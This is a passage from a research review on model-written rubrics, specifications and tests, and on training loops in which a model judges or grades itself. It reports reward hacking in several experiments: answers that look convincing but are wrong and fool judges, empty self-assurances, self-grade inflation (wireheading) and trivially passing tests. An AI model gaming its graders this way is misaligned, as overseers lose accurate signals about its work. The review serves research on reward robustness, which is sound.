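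Refinement mostly added criteria. It improved coverage of the reference rubrics, but the average precision score fell from 7.99 to 7.80. In the revision test, drafts revised with the first rubric met 4.03 more items of the reference rubric, so most of the gain over revising without a rubric came before refinement. The drafts were deliberately poor, so a model could improve them considerably without knowing anything about the reviewer.

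### Criteria borrowed from similar cases

A model with no comments to learn from can still use what experts asked for in similar cases. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) tested this on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics. A small model, Qwen3-14B, wrote a rubric for each medical question, with or without the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions as examples. Without the examples, it missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of its own criteria matched none of theirs. With them, these figures fell to 41% and 42%. The correlation between scores from the model's rubrics and scores from the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55. The model's rubrics also became more repetitive, so they could count the same concern twice.

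The gain depends on choosing relevant examples. On a second set of rubrics, for research questions, examples from similar questions raised similarity to human rubrics from 0.51 to 0.58, while arbitrary examples slightly lowered it. This fits the earlier argument about prior knowledge, because rubrics for similar questions are evidence about what physicians usually check, though not about the person asking.

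One question comes from a woman in labour at a rural health post without surgical facilities. The physicians' rubric rewards specific instructions, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first. The unaided model's rubric covers hospital transfer and danger signs only in general terms, and all five of its negative criteria penalise good behaviour. For example, it assigns −4 points to an answer that "does not downplay the urgency" of complications. The judge adds up the points for every criterion an answer meets. The positive criteria total 17 points and the negative ones −17, so an answer that did everything right would score 0, while one that met only the positive criteria would score 17.

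A strict judge would reward dangerous advice under these criteria, though a lenient one might read them as the model probably meant them. Such mistakes may help explain why physicians' own answers averaged slightly below zero under the unaided rubrics, compared with 0.37 under the physicians' rubrics. With the retrieved examples, the model made the mistake only once in its rubric for this question, in a criterion worth −10 points.

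### Postconditions and formal specifications

Researchers can test a check on code more directly by running it on programs they know to be right or wrong. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) had models turn descriptions of functions into postconditions, which are statements that must be true of a program's output whenever the program finishes successfully.

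One description asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list. The programmer wants to drop every number that occurs more than once, so [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 3, 4]. But the description could equally mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4]. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for each reading, and only the programmer could say which was right.

To score postconditions automatically, Endres and colleagues use a reference program, a set of test inputs and a set of faulty programs called mutants. A postcondition is correct if the reference program satisfies it on every test input. Its completeness is

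number of mutants that violate it on at least one test input ÷ number of mutants.

Both measures are necessary because a postcondition that is always true is correct but has a completeness of 0. The false-positive rate on the mutants is 1 minus completeness. To get realistic mistakes, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write 200 ordinary solutions and 200 deliberately faulty ones for each problem, and kept those that failed the tests in different ways.

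GPT-4 wrote postconditions for 164 short Python problems. When the prompt asked it to capture everything a function should do, 63% of the postconditions were correct, and the correct ones caught 85% of the mutants on average. When the prompt asked for only one aspect, 77% were correct, but the correct ones caught only 52% of the mutants. GPT-4 is an old model, but the trade-off is likely to remain, because a check that covers more behavior catches more mistakes but also has more ways to be wrong.

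The model also tended to choose checks that were easy to state. Almost half of the postconditions the researchers classified by hand included a check of the output's type, such as whether it is a whole number. These caught 27% of mutants on average. Checks that part of the output equals a particular expression caught 89%, but appeared in only 17.5% of the postconditions. Model-written postconditions can still be useful. They caught 64 of 525 historical bugs from real Java projects.

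Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, set a harder task on the same 164 problems. Given a description and a working program, models had to write a complete specification in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. A specification passed if a model could prove that the specification accepted all the correct test outputs and could not prove that it accepted any of the wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed on 28% of the problems, GPT-5 on 15% and Claude 4.5 Opus on about 15%.

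These low scores are weaker evidence of poor translation than they seem, because a proof can fail either because the specification is wrong or because the model couldn't find the proof. When Gemini attempted the same proofs for specifications written by human experts, only 30% passed the tests with correct outputs, hardly more than for its own. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty was writing valid Rocq rather than understanding what the program should do. Every specification that accepted all the correct outputs also passed the tests with wrong ones. However, the problems are simple, and the working program, unlike a vague complaint, leaves little doubt about what its author wanted.

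### The human criteria as a yardstick

All these comparisons assume that the human criteria are right, but those criteria are often only drafts. The physicians' rubric for the woman in labour awards 7 points for suggesting light pressure to help a prolonged labour, but deducts 10 for suggesting light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. People also change their criteria once they see outputs (criteria drift), so experts who write a rubric before reading any answers may later want a different one.

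Experts also make mistakes when they review finished checks. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) tested specifications by replacing correct outputs with wrong ones and checking whether the specifications still accepted them. One specification, for a program that finds the elements two lists share, required every element of the result to appear in both lists. It didn't require the result to include all the shared elements, so it accepted [4] where the right answer was [4, 5]. Human reviewers had labelled it "strong". Lahiri found similar gaps in at least two more of the 64 specifications, and also found several test cases that people had copied wrongly. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) writes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user."

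A model usually decides whether two criteria match, which adds further uncertainty. In RubricBench, the model's verdicts agreed with people's on 79% of a sample. The definition of a match matters even more. In Dhole's results, the share of unaided criteria that match nothing is 9% at one similarity threshold and 56% at a slightly higher one. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, found that an overall matching score fell from about 0.5 to 0.1 when the prompt required strict logical implication instead of similar meaning. A percentage of missed or invented criteria is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule.

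### Passing a rubric and failing it

Skalnes and colleagues avoid the matching problem by editing answers. They took 105 HealthBench questions with their expert rubrics, answers by GPT-5.6-Terra, and rubrics written by three recent models. GPT-5.6-Terra edited each answer as little as possible to pass every criterion of a model-written rubric, and a judge scored the edited answer on the expert rubric. The measure is the number of expert criteria the edit fixed minus the number it broke, divided by the number the original answer failed. If an answer had failed ten expert criteria and the edit fixed one without breaking any others, the result would be 10%.

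Editing answers to satisfy a generated rubric produced a gain clearly above zero only when Opus-5 wrote the rubric, and that gain was 11%. Rubrics by Qwen3.8-27B produced none, although they had scored moderately well on the usual measures of matching and correlation. Editing answers to fail a generated rubric had a much larger effect, because the edited answers also failed 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had passed before. This pattern held for all but two of the other models whose answers the researchers edited.

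A likely reason is that rubrics agree on basic qualities, which a strong model's answers already have, and differ on what would make a good answer better. When the researchers edited answers to meet one failed criterion at a time, 82% to 87% of the model-written criteria had no effect on any expert criterion. Answers edited to pass the expert rubric also gained little on the generated ones. These results show that meeting the models' extra criteria seldom produces what these experts asked for, but not that those criteria are bad. An agent that revises good work against its own rubric would therefore make many changes that do little for the person whose wishes the experts represent.

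The edits are the closest these comparisons come to optimization, but each is a single, minimal change by a model that knows which criteria to satisfy. Training selects among many outputs over many rounds and can find ways to score well that no editor would try. With training, an 11% gain after one edit could grow, level off or turn into a loss.

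## Training experiments in which a model judges itself

Several research groups have trained models for many rounds on scores that a language model gave to its own answers. In most of these experiments, people wrote the check, often as a single question such as "Is the answer correct?" This leaves little room for error in translating feedback into a check, so the failures are mostly grading errors. The tasks tend to have known answers, so the researchers can measure how far the scores drift from actual correctness.

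### The self-rewarding algorithm

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, gave the method its usual form. The researchers, at Meta and New York University, first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, whose scores agreed with the way people had ranked the same answers. They then repeated five steps:

1. A model writes new prompts in the style of the human-written ones. In the main experiments, a separate model that never changed did this.
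2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5. It does so three times, and the average counts.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. The model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization, and the resulting model starts the next round.

The judging prompt stayed the same throughout. It adds up to five points, covering relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.

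The paper describes three iterations, but the first trained the model on human examples, so only the second and third used the model's own scores. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, was 9.94% after the first iteration, 15.38% after the second and 20.44% after the third. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and later versions beat the starting model by growing margins. The model improved less in mathematics and reasoning.

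The model also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings on 78.7% of pairs after the first iteration and 81.7% after the third. The human judging examples had contributed far more, since the model trained without them agreed on 65.1%. The wording of the judging prompt mattered even more. When that same model used another five-point prompt, which described levels of quality instead of points to add up, it agreed with people on only 26.6% of pairs.

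The average answer also more than doubled in length, from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. Judges often favour long answers, so length may explain some of the higher win rate. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged this and left open whether reward hacking could occur in their method.

A later experiment raised doubts about the model's scores. Preference optimization gives a model a second, implicit ranking of answers, based on how much training has raised each answer's probability. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that this ranking and the model's explicit scores disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Training the two to agree, and using only the pairs on which they did, improved the model's win rate, although both come from the same model and can agree on a mistake.

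### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) made two changes to the method. First, the model also compared two of its own verdicts on the same answer, chose the one that followed the judging prompt more accurately, and trained on that choice. Second, to keep answers from getting longer, the researchers used the shortest answer with a near-top score as the better one in each pair and the longest answer with a near-bottom score as the worse one.

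Four rounds of training raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate from 22.9% to 39.4%, while the average answer stayed at about 2,000 characters. The win rate reached 35.5% with length control but no training of the judge.

The model also became a more lenient judge. When two verdicts gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 97.7% of the time after one round of training. Its average score for a set of answers by the original, unchanged model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. Its agreement with human rankings improved early on, but the improvement didn't last.

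A second layer of judging can catch a careless verdict but can't correct the judging prompt itself, because it only compares how well verdicts follow that prompt.

### Convincing wrong answers

Win rates judged by another language model don't measure whether answers are becoming more correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, therefore used GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, and added a held-out check that compared each final answer with the right one. Neither the model in training nor the judge saw this check. In each round, a Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without a reference answer. Training then favoured accepted answers over rejected ones.

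After two rounds of training, the 4-billion-parameter model approved 94% of its own answers to 1,319 test questions, up from 72%. The share of correct answers was 21% before training and 20% after. These figures are averages over three runs. In a smaller test, approval stayed near 90% through five rounds.

When Zhou had the original judge score the new answers to 128 of the questions, its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the judge hadn't simply become more lenient. The wrong answers it accepted were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors. They were also shorter on average than before, so padding doesn't explain the change.

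In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead of the judge's approval. The inflation disappeared, but accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points. The model evidently had little room to improve under these conditions even with a perfect check, so the judge doesn't fully explain the flat accuracy.

Judges not used in the training also accepted wrong answers more often after it. The false-positive rate rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 57% to 77% for the larger Qwen3-14B. An ensemble of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, which accepted an answer only if all three did, passed 44% of wrong answers before training. After training, it passed 55% in one run and 65% on average over three runs.

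Training directly against the ensemble raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge outside the ensemble also accepted far more of them. Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so a more plausible-looking answer is more likely to pass every one of them, however the ensemble combines their votes.

### How large the gap can be

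A short derivation shows when there is room for such a gap. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f its false-positive rate. The judge then accepts a share

p = a × t + (1 − a) × f

of all answers. Subtracting a gives the gap between approval and accuracy:

p − a = (1 − a) × f − a × (1 − t).

Since f is at most 1 and a × (1 − t) is at least 0, the gap is at most 1 − a. Approval can exceed accuracy by up to 80 percentage points when 20% of answers are correct, but by at most 10 when 90% are correct.

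This bound holds for any judge, because no judge can approve more than 100% of answers. Zhou calls it falsifiable, but the experiments can only test how close training comes to it. The table uses accuracy before training, which assumes that training doesn't make the model less accurate.

| Setting | Correct before training | Largest possible gap (points) | Gap after training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
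| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 |

The main result comes from the first row, where Zhou switched off the model's reasoning mode and told it to return only a final answer and a brief record of its steps, to keep accuracy low. With reasoning allowed, the gap was much smaller, and on TruthfulQA the judge approved slightly fewer answers than were correct. The main result is therefore a poor guide to how Qwen3-4B would behave on school mathematics in normal use.

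A small gap doesn't prove that the judge is good, though. With reasoning allowed, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but the gap was small because few answers were wrong.

Hard tasks can also keep accuracy low without any suppression. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning freely, wrote correct programs for about 30% of a set of recent coding problems. Without any training, Zhou then had the judge select the program it rated best from a growing number of attempts. As the number of attempts rose to 16, the gap between the judge's approval and success on hidden tests grew from 20 to 59 points, while the success rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

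The outcome also varies by chance. When Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment with Gemma-3-12B, approval rose clearly in three of five runs and not at all in the other two.

### Answering before judging

Telling the judge to be careful didn't help much. When Zhou instructed it to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject an answer when uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. That false-positive rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer first and accept a submission only if the two matched. The judge could see the submitted answer in both cases.

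The remedy is based on the fact that a judge that solves a problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. The judge given the careful instruction had a false-positive rate of 71.9%, about ten times that, so it can't have been solving the problems independently. Zhou concludes that the submitted answer had biased the judge towards it.

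Zhou also used a stricter version of this check as the training reward, hiding the submitted answer from the judge while it worked. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

Answering first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. On the coding problems, it reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 to 23 points, but raised it slightly for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong. Some of the benefit may also come from extra computation. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems could write up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the ordinary judge was limited to 256.

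### Early gains and late collapse

Self-judging can make a model much more accurate if the model has room to improve. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) asked a model "Is the answer correct?" about its own solution and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when they rewarded correct answers directly.

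They then continued training far beyond that point. Accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer many times, and contained assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the scores of four different models made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

Showing the judge a few correct answers helped far more. With answers to 10% of the training questions, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly, even though the judge still scored all the other questions without help. This probably worked because empty assurances no longer raised the model's score on the questions with known answers, and the model couldn't tell which questions those were, so it learned to avoid such assurances on all of them.

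When the goal is honest reasoning, however, a judge with a well-chosen question can provide a better reward than an answer key. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in each training prompt and a random answer in each test prompt. Models rewarded for right answers, or by a judge asked "Is the answer correct?", learned to justify whatever answer the prompt contained. A model whose judge was asked whether the solution followed logically from the problem reached over 80% accuracy in the same test.

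Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, also found that the wording of the judging prompt matters. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as (7 × 3) − 2 for 19. A fixed copy of the model judged the solutions. With three of the four judging prompts, the model learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. This did not happen with the fourth and most explicit prompt, and the model improved by about 20%, as much as when a program checked the arithmetic.

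That success depended on a program that could check every solution. The researchers revised the prompt repeatedly to reduce false positives, which they could not have counted without the program. A developer with the same model but no such program would have had little reason to prefer the fourth prompt to the others.

Deceptive formatting and misleading calculations misled small judges but largely didn't affect GPT-4o, whose verdicts also depended less on the wording of its prompt. GPT-4o didn't need to be better at the task than the model it judged. It scored 42% on problems from an MIT integration contest, but training against its verdicts raised a Qwen model's score from 50% to 67%. The researchers stopped training because of cost while the model was still improving, so the run doesn't show whether its performance would have collapsed later.

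A judge can also be useful without being very accurate. On simpler integrals, Qwen 2.5 7B accepted about 10% of incorrect solutions and rejected about 10% of correct ones, but training on its verdicts improved the model.

### When the grade itself is the reward

In all these experiments, the model had to write an answer that a judge would accept. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, removed even that requirement. Wireheading means interfering with the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles, under three conditions:

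- The reward came from an outside measure of quality, and the model gave no grade.
- The model graded its answer, but the reward still came from the outside measure.
- The model's own grade was the reward.

A model in the third condition can write nonsense, give it a grade of 1 and receive the highest possible reward. An honest grade for imperfect work receives less reward, so the best strategy is to inflate grades. Llama-3.1-8B learned this strategy when it was trained to summarize articles. Its reward rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when it was trained with the outside reward.

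The difference between grade and quality was largest for summaries, at about 0.92, and was about 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate grades most on ambiguous tasks. But they measured summary quality with ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. This may also explain part of the overconfidence that remained on summaries when the grade had no effect on the reward. That overconfidence was about 0.55 for summaries and close to zero or negative for the other tasks.

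Inflation doesn't always replace learning. Mistral-7B inflated its grades in arithmetic, yet still answered 75% of the problems correctly.

### Rewards for agreement

Other methods, like R-Zero, have no judge and reward each answer that matches the most common one among the model's attempts. The most common answer is often right, because wrong answers tend to differ from each other.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 attempts at each problem. On two of three training sets, the model's best performance matched that of training with correct answers. On the third and hardest, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy from training with correct answers, and then fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every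 problem, which maximizes the reward because the attempts always agree. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes the same early success and later collapse across rewards of this kind.

Shafayat and colleagues delayed or avoided the collapse in three ways. They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, took the majority answers from the original model instead of the one being trained, or trained only on the easiest third of the problems. The last two can work without known answers. For the third, the researchers could identify easy problems by how often the attempts agreed.

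None of these measures makes a wrong majority right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, training on this reward drives the model towards the answer it already considers most likely. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, examine whether exploration can help, meaning any addition to the training that keeps several answers in play. In one version of their model, the reward for an answer is the probability that another attempt agrees with it, and a second term of strength c pulls all answers towards equal probability. With ten possible answers, the result depends on c:

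- Below 0.1, the model almost always settles on whichever answer was most common at the start.
- Above about 0.28, it ends up giving all ten answers the same probability.
- In between, the outcome depends on how strongly it favoured one answer at the start.

This kind of exploration treats all answers alike, so it never moves a less common answer ahead of a more common one. It can only keep the right answer available for someone or something else to choose. In a test on math problems, a bonus for rare answers raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct, but lowered the accuracy of a single attempt.

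These results treat each question separately, but training on many questions changes parameters that all of them share. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) shows why this can make a reward with many errors useful. Each question in effect pushes the model in some direction. If 256 equally strong pushes all point the same way, their total is 256 times one push, but if their directions are random, the total is only about 16 times one push, the square root of 256. Errors that differ from question to question therefore largely cancel, while what the correct labels have in common adds up.

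In tests on five models, Wilson and colleagues found that, after correcting for noise, majority votes and right answers pushed the model in the same direction on average. The combined update made the right answer more likely for 82% of the 76 questions where the majority was wrong. Reversing up to 30% of the correct labels at random did not change the direction, but reversing the same share by a rule that targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones eliminated the agreement. The model trained on right answers still finished ahead of the one trained on majority votes.

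When an agent misreads a complaint, it makes the same error across all its outputs. For example, if a user says of some summaries, "I don't trust them", and the agent turns this into a ban on the word "may", the check pushes every summary in the same wrong direction, and adding more summaries won't cancel the error.

### Complaints without a known answer

The design of these experiments makes hacking visible. Without the held-out check, Zhou's model would have appeared to improve from 72% to 94%. A manager who complains about padded summaries has no answer key, so a rising score could mean that the summaries are better or only that they are more convincing. Several of the protections also depend on known answers, including the choice of a robust prompt for Countdown and the 1% of questions that stabilized training.

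Having the judge answer first is hard to transfer for the same reason. The judge would have to write its own summary and compare it with the agent's, but two good summaries of the same quarter may share few sentences. The judge would then have to decide whether the differences matter, which is the question the method was meant to settle.

The remedy also relies on the judge making different mistakes from the model it judges. If both read "padded" as "too long", the judge's own summary will be short too, and the comparison will seem to confirm the misreading. Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection. Future research could extend it to open-ended work, Zhou suggests, for example by having the judge commit to a rubric or executable tests.

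Committing to a rubric before reading the draft would keep the draft from influencing the criteria. But the models in RubricBench also wrote their rubrics without seeing the answers, and those rubrics were still much worse than the human ones. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) reports more encouraging results for rubrics, which made all the judges it tested more robust to reward hacking. It still calls the evaluation of creative writing and open-ended dialogue a critical gap.

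Reviewing 50 of 5,000 summaries could keep an agent's training on track if a few verdicts from the manager worked as well as a few known answers did for Rentschler and Roberts. That is a big assumption, because the answers to school math problems are exact and never change, while a manager may miss an unsupported claim or judge the fiftieth summary by a different standard from the first.

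## Training experiments in which a model writes the tests as code

The main attraction of having a model write its checks as code is that a program, unlike a judge, won't accept a wrong answer because it looks right. If the check is "fewer than 300 words", a computer counts the words and gets the same result every time. The few grading errors that remain come from faults in running the program, such as a time limit that fails a correct but slow solution. Errors in translating the feedback into code also remain, because running the code can't show whether it tests what the person wanted.

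### From generated examples to generated tests

Models were writing their own training examples before they began writing tests for them. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with 175 tasks written by people and had GPT-3 write more. For each new task, the model wrote an instruction, an input if the task needed one, and an answer. They then used simple rules to remove instructions that closely resembled existing ones or mentioned images or graphs, and answers that only repeated the input. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples.

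None of these rules checked whether an answer was right. One of the researchers inspected 200 random examples and found that 92% had a valid instruction and 79% a suitable input, but only 58% had an acceptable answer, and 54% were valid in every part. Training GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by word overlap with reference answers. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations, scored 40.8. The original GPT-3 could hardly follow instructions and often didn't know when to stop, so it could learn even from a wrong answer in the right form. Such noisy data would probably help a more capable model less.

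Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, added model-written tests to this approach. Their method, AutoIF, has five steps:

1. People write a few instructions with one constraint each, such as a length limit, and a model writes variations.
2. For each instruction, the model writes several verification functions and several test cases. A verification function is a short program that decides whether an answer follows the instruction, and a test case is a sample answer with the expected verdict.
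3. A computer runs every function on every test case. A function stays if it gives the expected verdict on more than half of the test cases, and a test case stays if more than half of the functions agree with it. AutoIF discards any instruction left without a function or a test case.
4. The model translates each remaining function back into an instruction. A second model compares this with the original, and AutoIF discards the instruction if the two contradict each other.
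5. AutoIF attaches the instructions to real user questions, and the model writes answers for the functions to score. The model also rates how well each instruction fits its question, because a request for a news article doesn't go with a limit of two words.

Answers that pass become training examples. For preference optimization, AutoIF pairs them with answers that failed every function.

Two large models improved after training on data they had generated themselves. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that code can check, LLaMA3-70B went from following 88.8% of instructions to 90.4%, and Qwen2-72B from 86.9% to 88.0%. The gains were larger on FollowBench, which includes open-ended instructions and uses GPT-4 as a judge. LLaMA3-70B's score rose from 60.9 to 66.5, and Qwen2-72B's from 62.9 to 67.5. Training on constraints that code can check therefore seems to help models follow some other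 constraints too. Alibaba also used AutoIF for its released Qwen2-Instruct models.

When a model better at programming generated the training data, however, the gain was larger only on IFEval, the benchmark scored by code. With data from Qwen2-72B, the much smaller Qwen2-7B gained 4.5 points on IFEval and 4.3 on FollowBench. With data from GPT-4, which is better at programming, it gained 16.0 and 3.4 points. GPT-4 also wrote the answers and produced more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tests.

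### A friendly tone, as checked by code

An example shows what AutoIF's filters can and can't catch. Suppose the instruction is "Write in a friendly tone", and the model writes three functions and four test cases.

| Test case | Expected | A: has an exclamation mark | B: has an exclamation mark or emoji | C: has the word "friendly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hi! Great question!" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
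| "Thanks so much for asking!" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| "Request denied." | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| "See section 4." | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Function C is right on two of the four test cases. It needs more than half, so the filter removes it. Functions A and B are right on all four, and at least two functions are right on each test case. Back-translation turns function A into "Use an exclamation mark", which doesn't contradict "Write in a friendly tone", so the instruction is kept.

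The surviving check accepts "Your claim is denied! Do not write again!" and rejects "I'm sorry about the delay. Let me sort this out for you today." Cross-checking fails when most of the functions and test cases share the same mistake. Here, the filter caught a function that disagreed with the rest, but it couldn't catch the idea that friendliness means exclamation marks, because the functions and the test cases shared it.

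Removing the cross-check lowered Qwen2-7B's IFEval score by 3.0 points, and removing back-translation lowered it by 1.7 points. A stricter rule could require the back-translated instruction to imply the original one, but it would discard an instruction to be friendly. Using an exclamation mark doesn't imply friendliness, and hardly any short program tests for something that does.

These pipelines therefore favour requirements that code can measure. They keep length limits, required words and formats, but drop tone and tact or reduce them to checks on punctuation. Training then most strongly rewards the part of a request that is easiest to count, such as the word limit in the manager example.

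### Reward code rewritten after a person's comments

Some robotics experiments come closer to the manager's situation, because a person comments on the result and a model rewrites the check. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a one-sentence goal and a description of a simulated robot and its surroundings. GPT-4 wrote reward code that scored the robot's behaviour at each moment, for instance by how close its gripper was to a cube. Reinforcement learning then trained a policy on that score. A person commented on a video of the result, GPT-4 rewrote the code, and training started again.

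In one experiment, a robot had to stack one cube on another. When GPT-4 had seen an expert's reward code for a similar task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%. Without such an example, the first code was worse and the comments helped less. The goal was clear throughout, so the comments mainly helped GPT-4 write a reward that the robot could learn from.

In another experiment, the instruction was to make a four-legged robot called Ant lie down, but it didn't specify which way up the robot should be. With reward code written without feedback, the researchers counted 98 of 100 attempts as successful. After the comment that "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up", GPT-4 rewrote the reward and the new policy did what the commenter wanted. This is a direct example of feedback correcting a translation error, but it is a single case, and the researchers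 wrote the comments themselves. They looked only at the videos and learning curves, as an ordinary user would, but they knew how the system worked.

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) mostly replaced human feedback with a fixed measure of success. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions at a time, and the researchers trained a policy on each. GPT-4 then revised the most successful function, using a record of how each part of the reward had changed during training. The final rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks. In an experiment on some of these tasks, average performance fell by 28.6% when GPT-4 received only the success score, which gave it little idea of what to change.

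Most of the model-written rewards were only weakly correlated with the experts' rewards, and a few were negatively correlated but still worked much better than the experts'. A mismatch between model-written and human-written criteria is therefore not always a translation error. The success measure showed which rewards were better, which the comparisons of rubrics usually couldn't.

But the success measure could also miss things people care about. In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic record with a person's written comments on a running humanoid robot. They then showed 20 people two videos in random order, one of the robot trained with these comments and one of the robot trained with the reward that scored best on the fixed measure. A large majority preferred the robot trained with the comments. It ran a little slower, but its gait was safer and more stable, as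 the commenter had asked. The experiment covers only one behaviour, and the viewers chose the video they liked better without judging how well it matched the commenter's wishes.

Later work removed the person from the process. In *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024) tried to correct the numbers in model-written rewards, which can be little more than guesses. In one earlier case, a model set a robot's torso height at 0.3 metres for a moonwalk and, when asked why, called the value arbitrary. In their method, a model writes the reward code and then ranks the robot's attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers until the code ranks the attempts similarly. The method assumes that the model ranks attempts as a person would.

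The model ranks the attempts from text descriptions, which list only the quantities that the reward code already uses. If the code had ignored the Ant's orientation, the descriptions would have left it out too, and the ranking couldn't have revealed a problem that a person watching the video could see.

### Rewarding a model for good tests

In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to write both programs and tests, whereas the robotics experiments trained a policy but not the model that wrote the reward. Their method, CURE, has the model write 16 solutions and 16 tests for each programming problem, then runs every solution on every test. After training, the model can use its tests to choose the solution that passes the most of them.

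Whether this choice is reliable depends on three quantities. Let p_u be the share of generated tests that are correct. Let p01 be the probability that a wrong solution passes a correct test, and p00 the probability that it passes an incorrect one. The analysis assumes that a correct solution passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one, so it passes a share p_u of all tests. A wrong solution passes a share p_u × p01 + (1 − p_u) × p00. The difference is

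μ = p_u × (1 − p01) − (1 − p_u) × p00.

If μ is above zero, a correct solution becomes almost certain to beat a wrong one as the number of tests grows. With a larger μ, fewer tests are needed.

A simple reward gives a test 1 point if all correct solutions pass it and 0 otherwise, but this encourages trivial tests. For a sorting program, a test that checks that an empty list stays empty earns the full point, although most wrong programs pass it too. A harder test earns no more and is more likely to contain a mistake. Training on this reward can therefore push p_u and p01 towards 1 together, which leaves μ close to zero. The same problem arose with postconditions, where a statement that is always true is correct but rejects no wrong programs.

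CURE instead gives a test one point for each wrong solution that fails it, provided that all the correct solutions pass. If any correct solution fails, the test loses one point for each wrong solution that passes. Suppose 6 of the 16 solutions are correct. A test that every solution passes earns 0 points. If all the correct solutions pass and 7 wrong ones fail, the test earns 7 points. If a correct solution fails and 4 wrong ones pass, the test scores −4.

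In a comparison using a 14-billion-parameter model, wrong programs still passed 36.5% of correct tests (p01) with CURE's reward, down from 42.2% with the simple reward. They passed 9.1% of incorrect tests (p00), down from 14.7%. Across the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, CURE raised the share of correct tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points and the share of correct programs by 5.3 percentage points.

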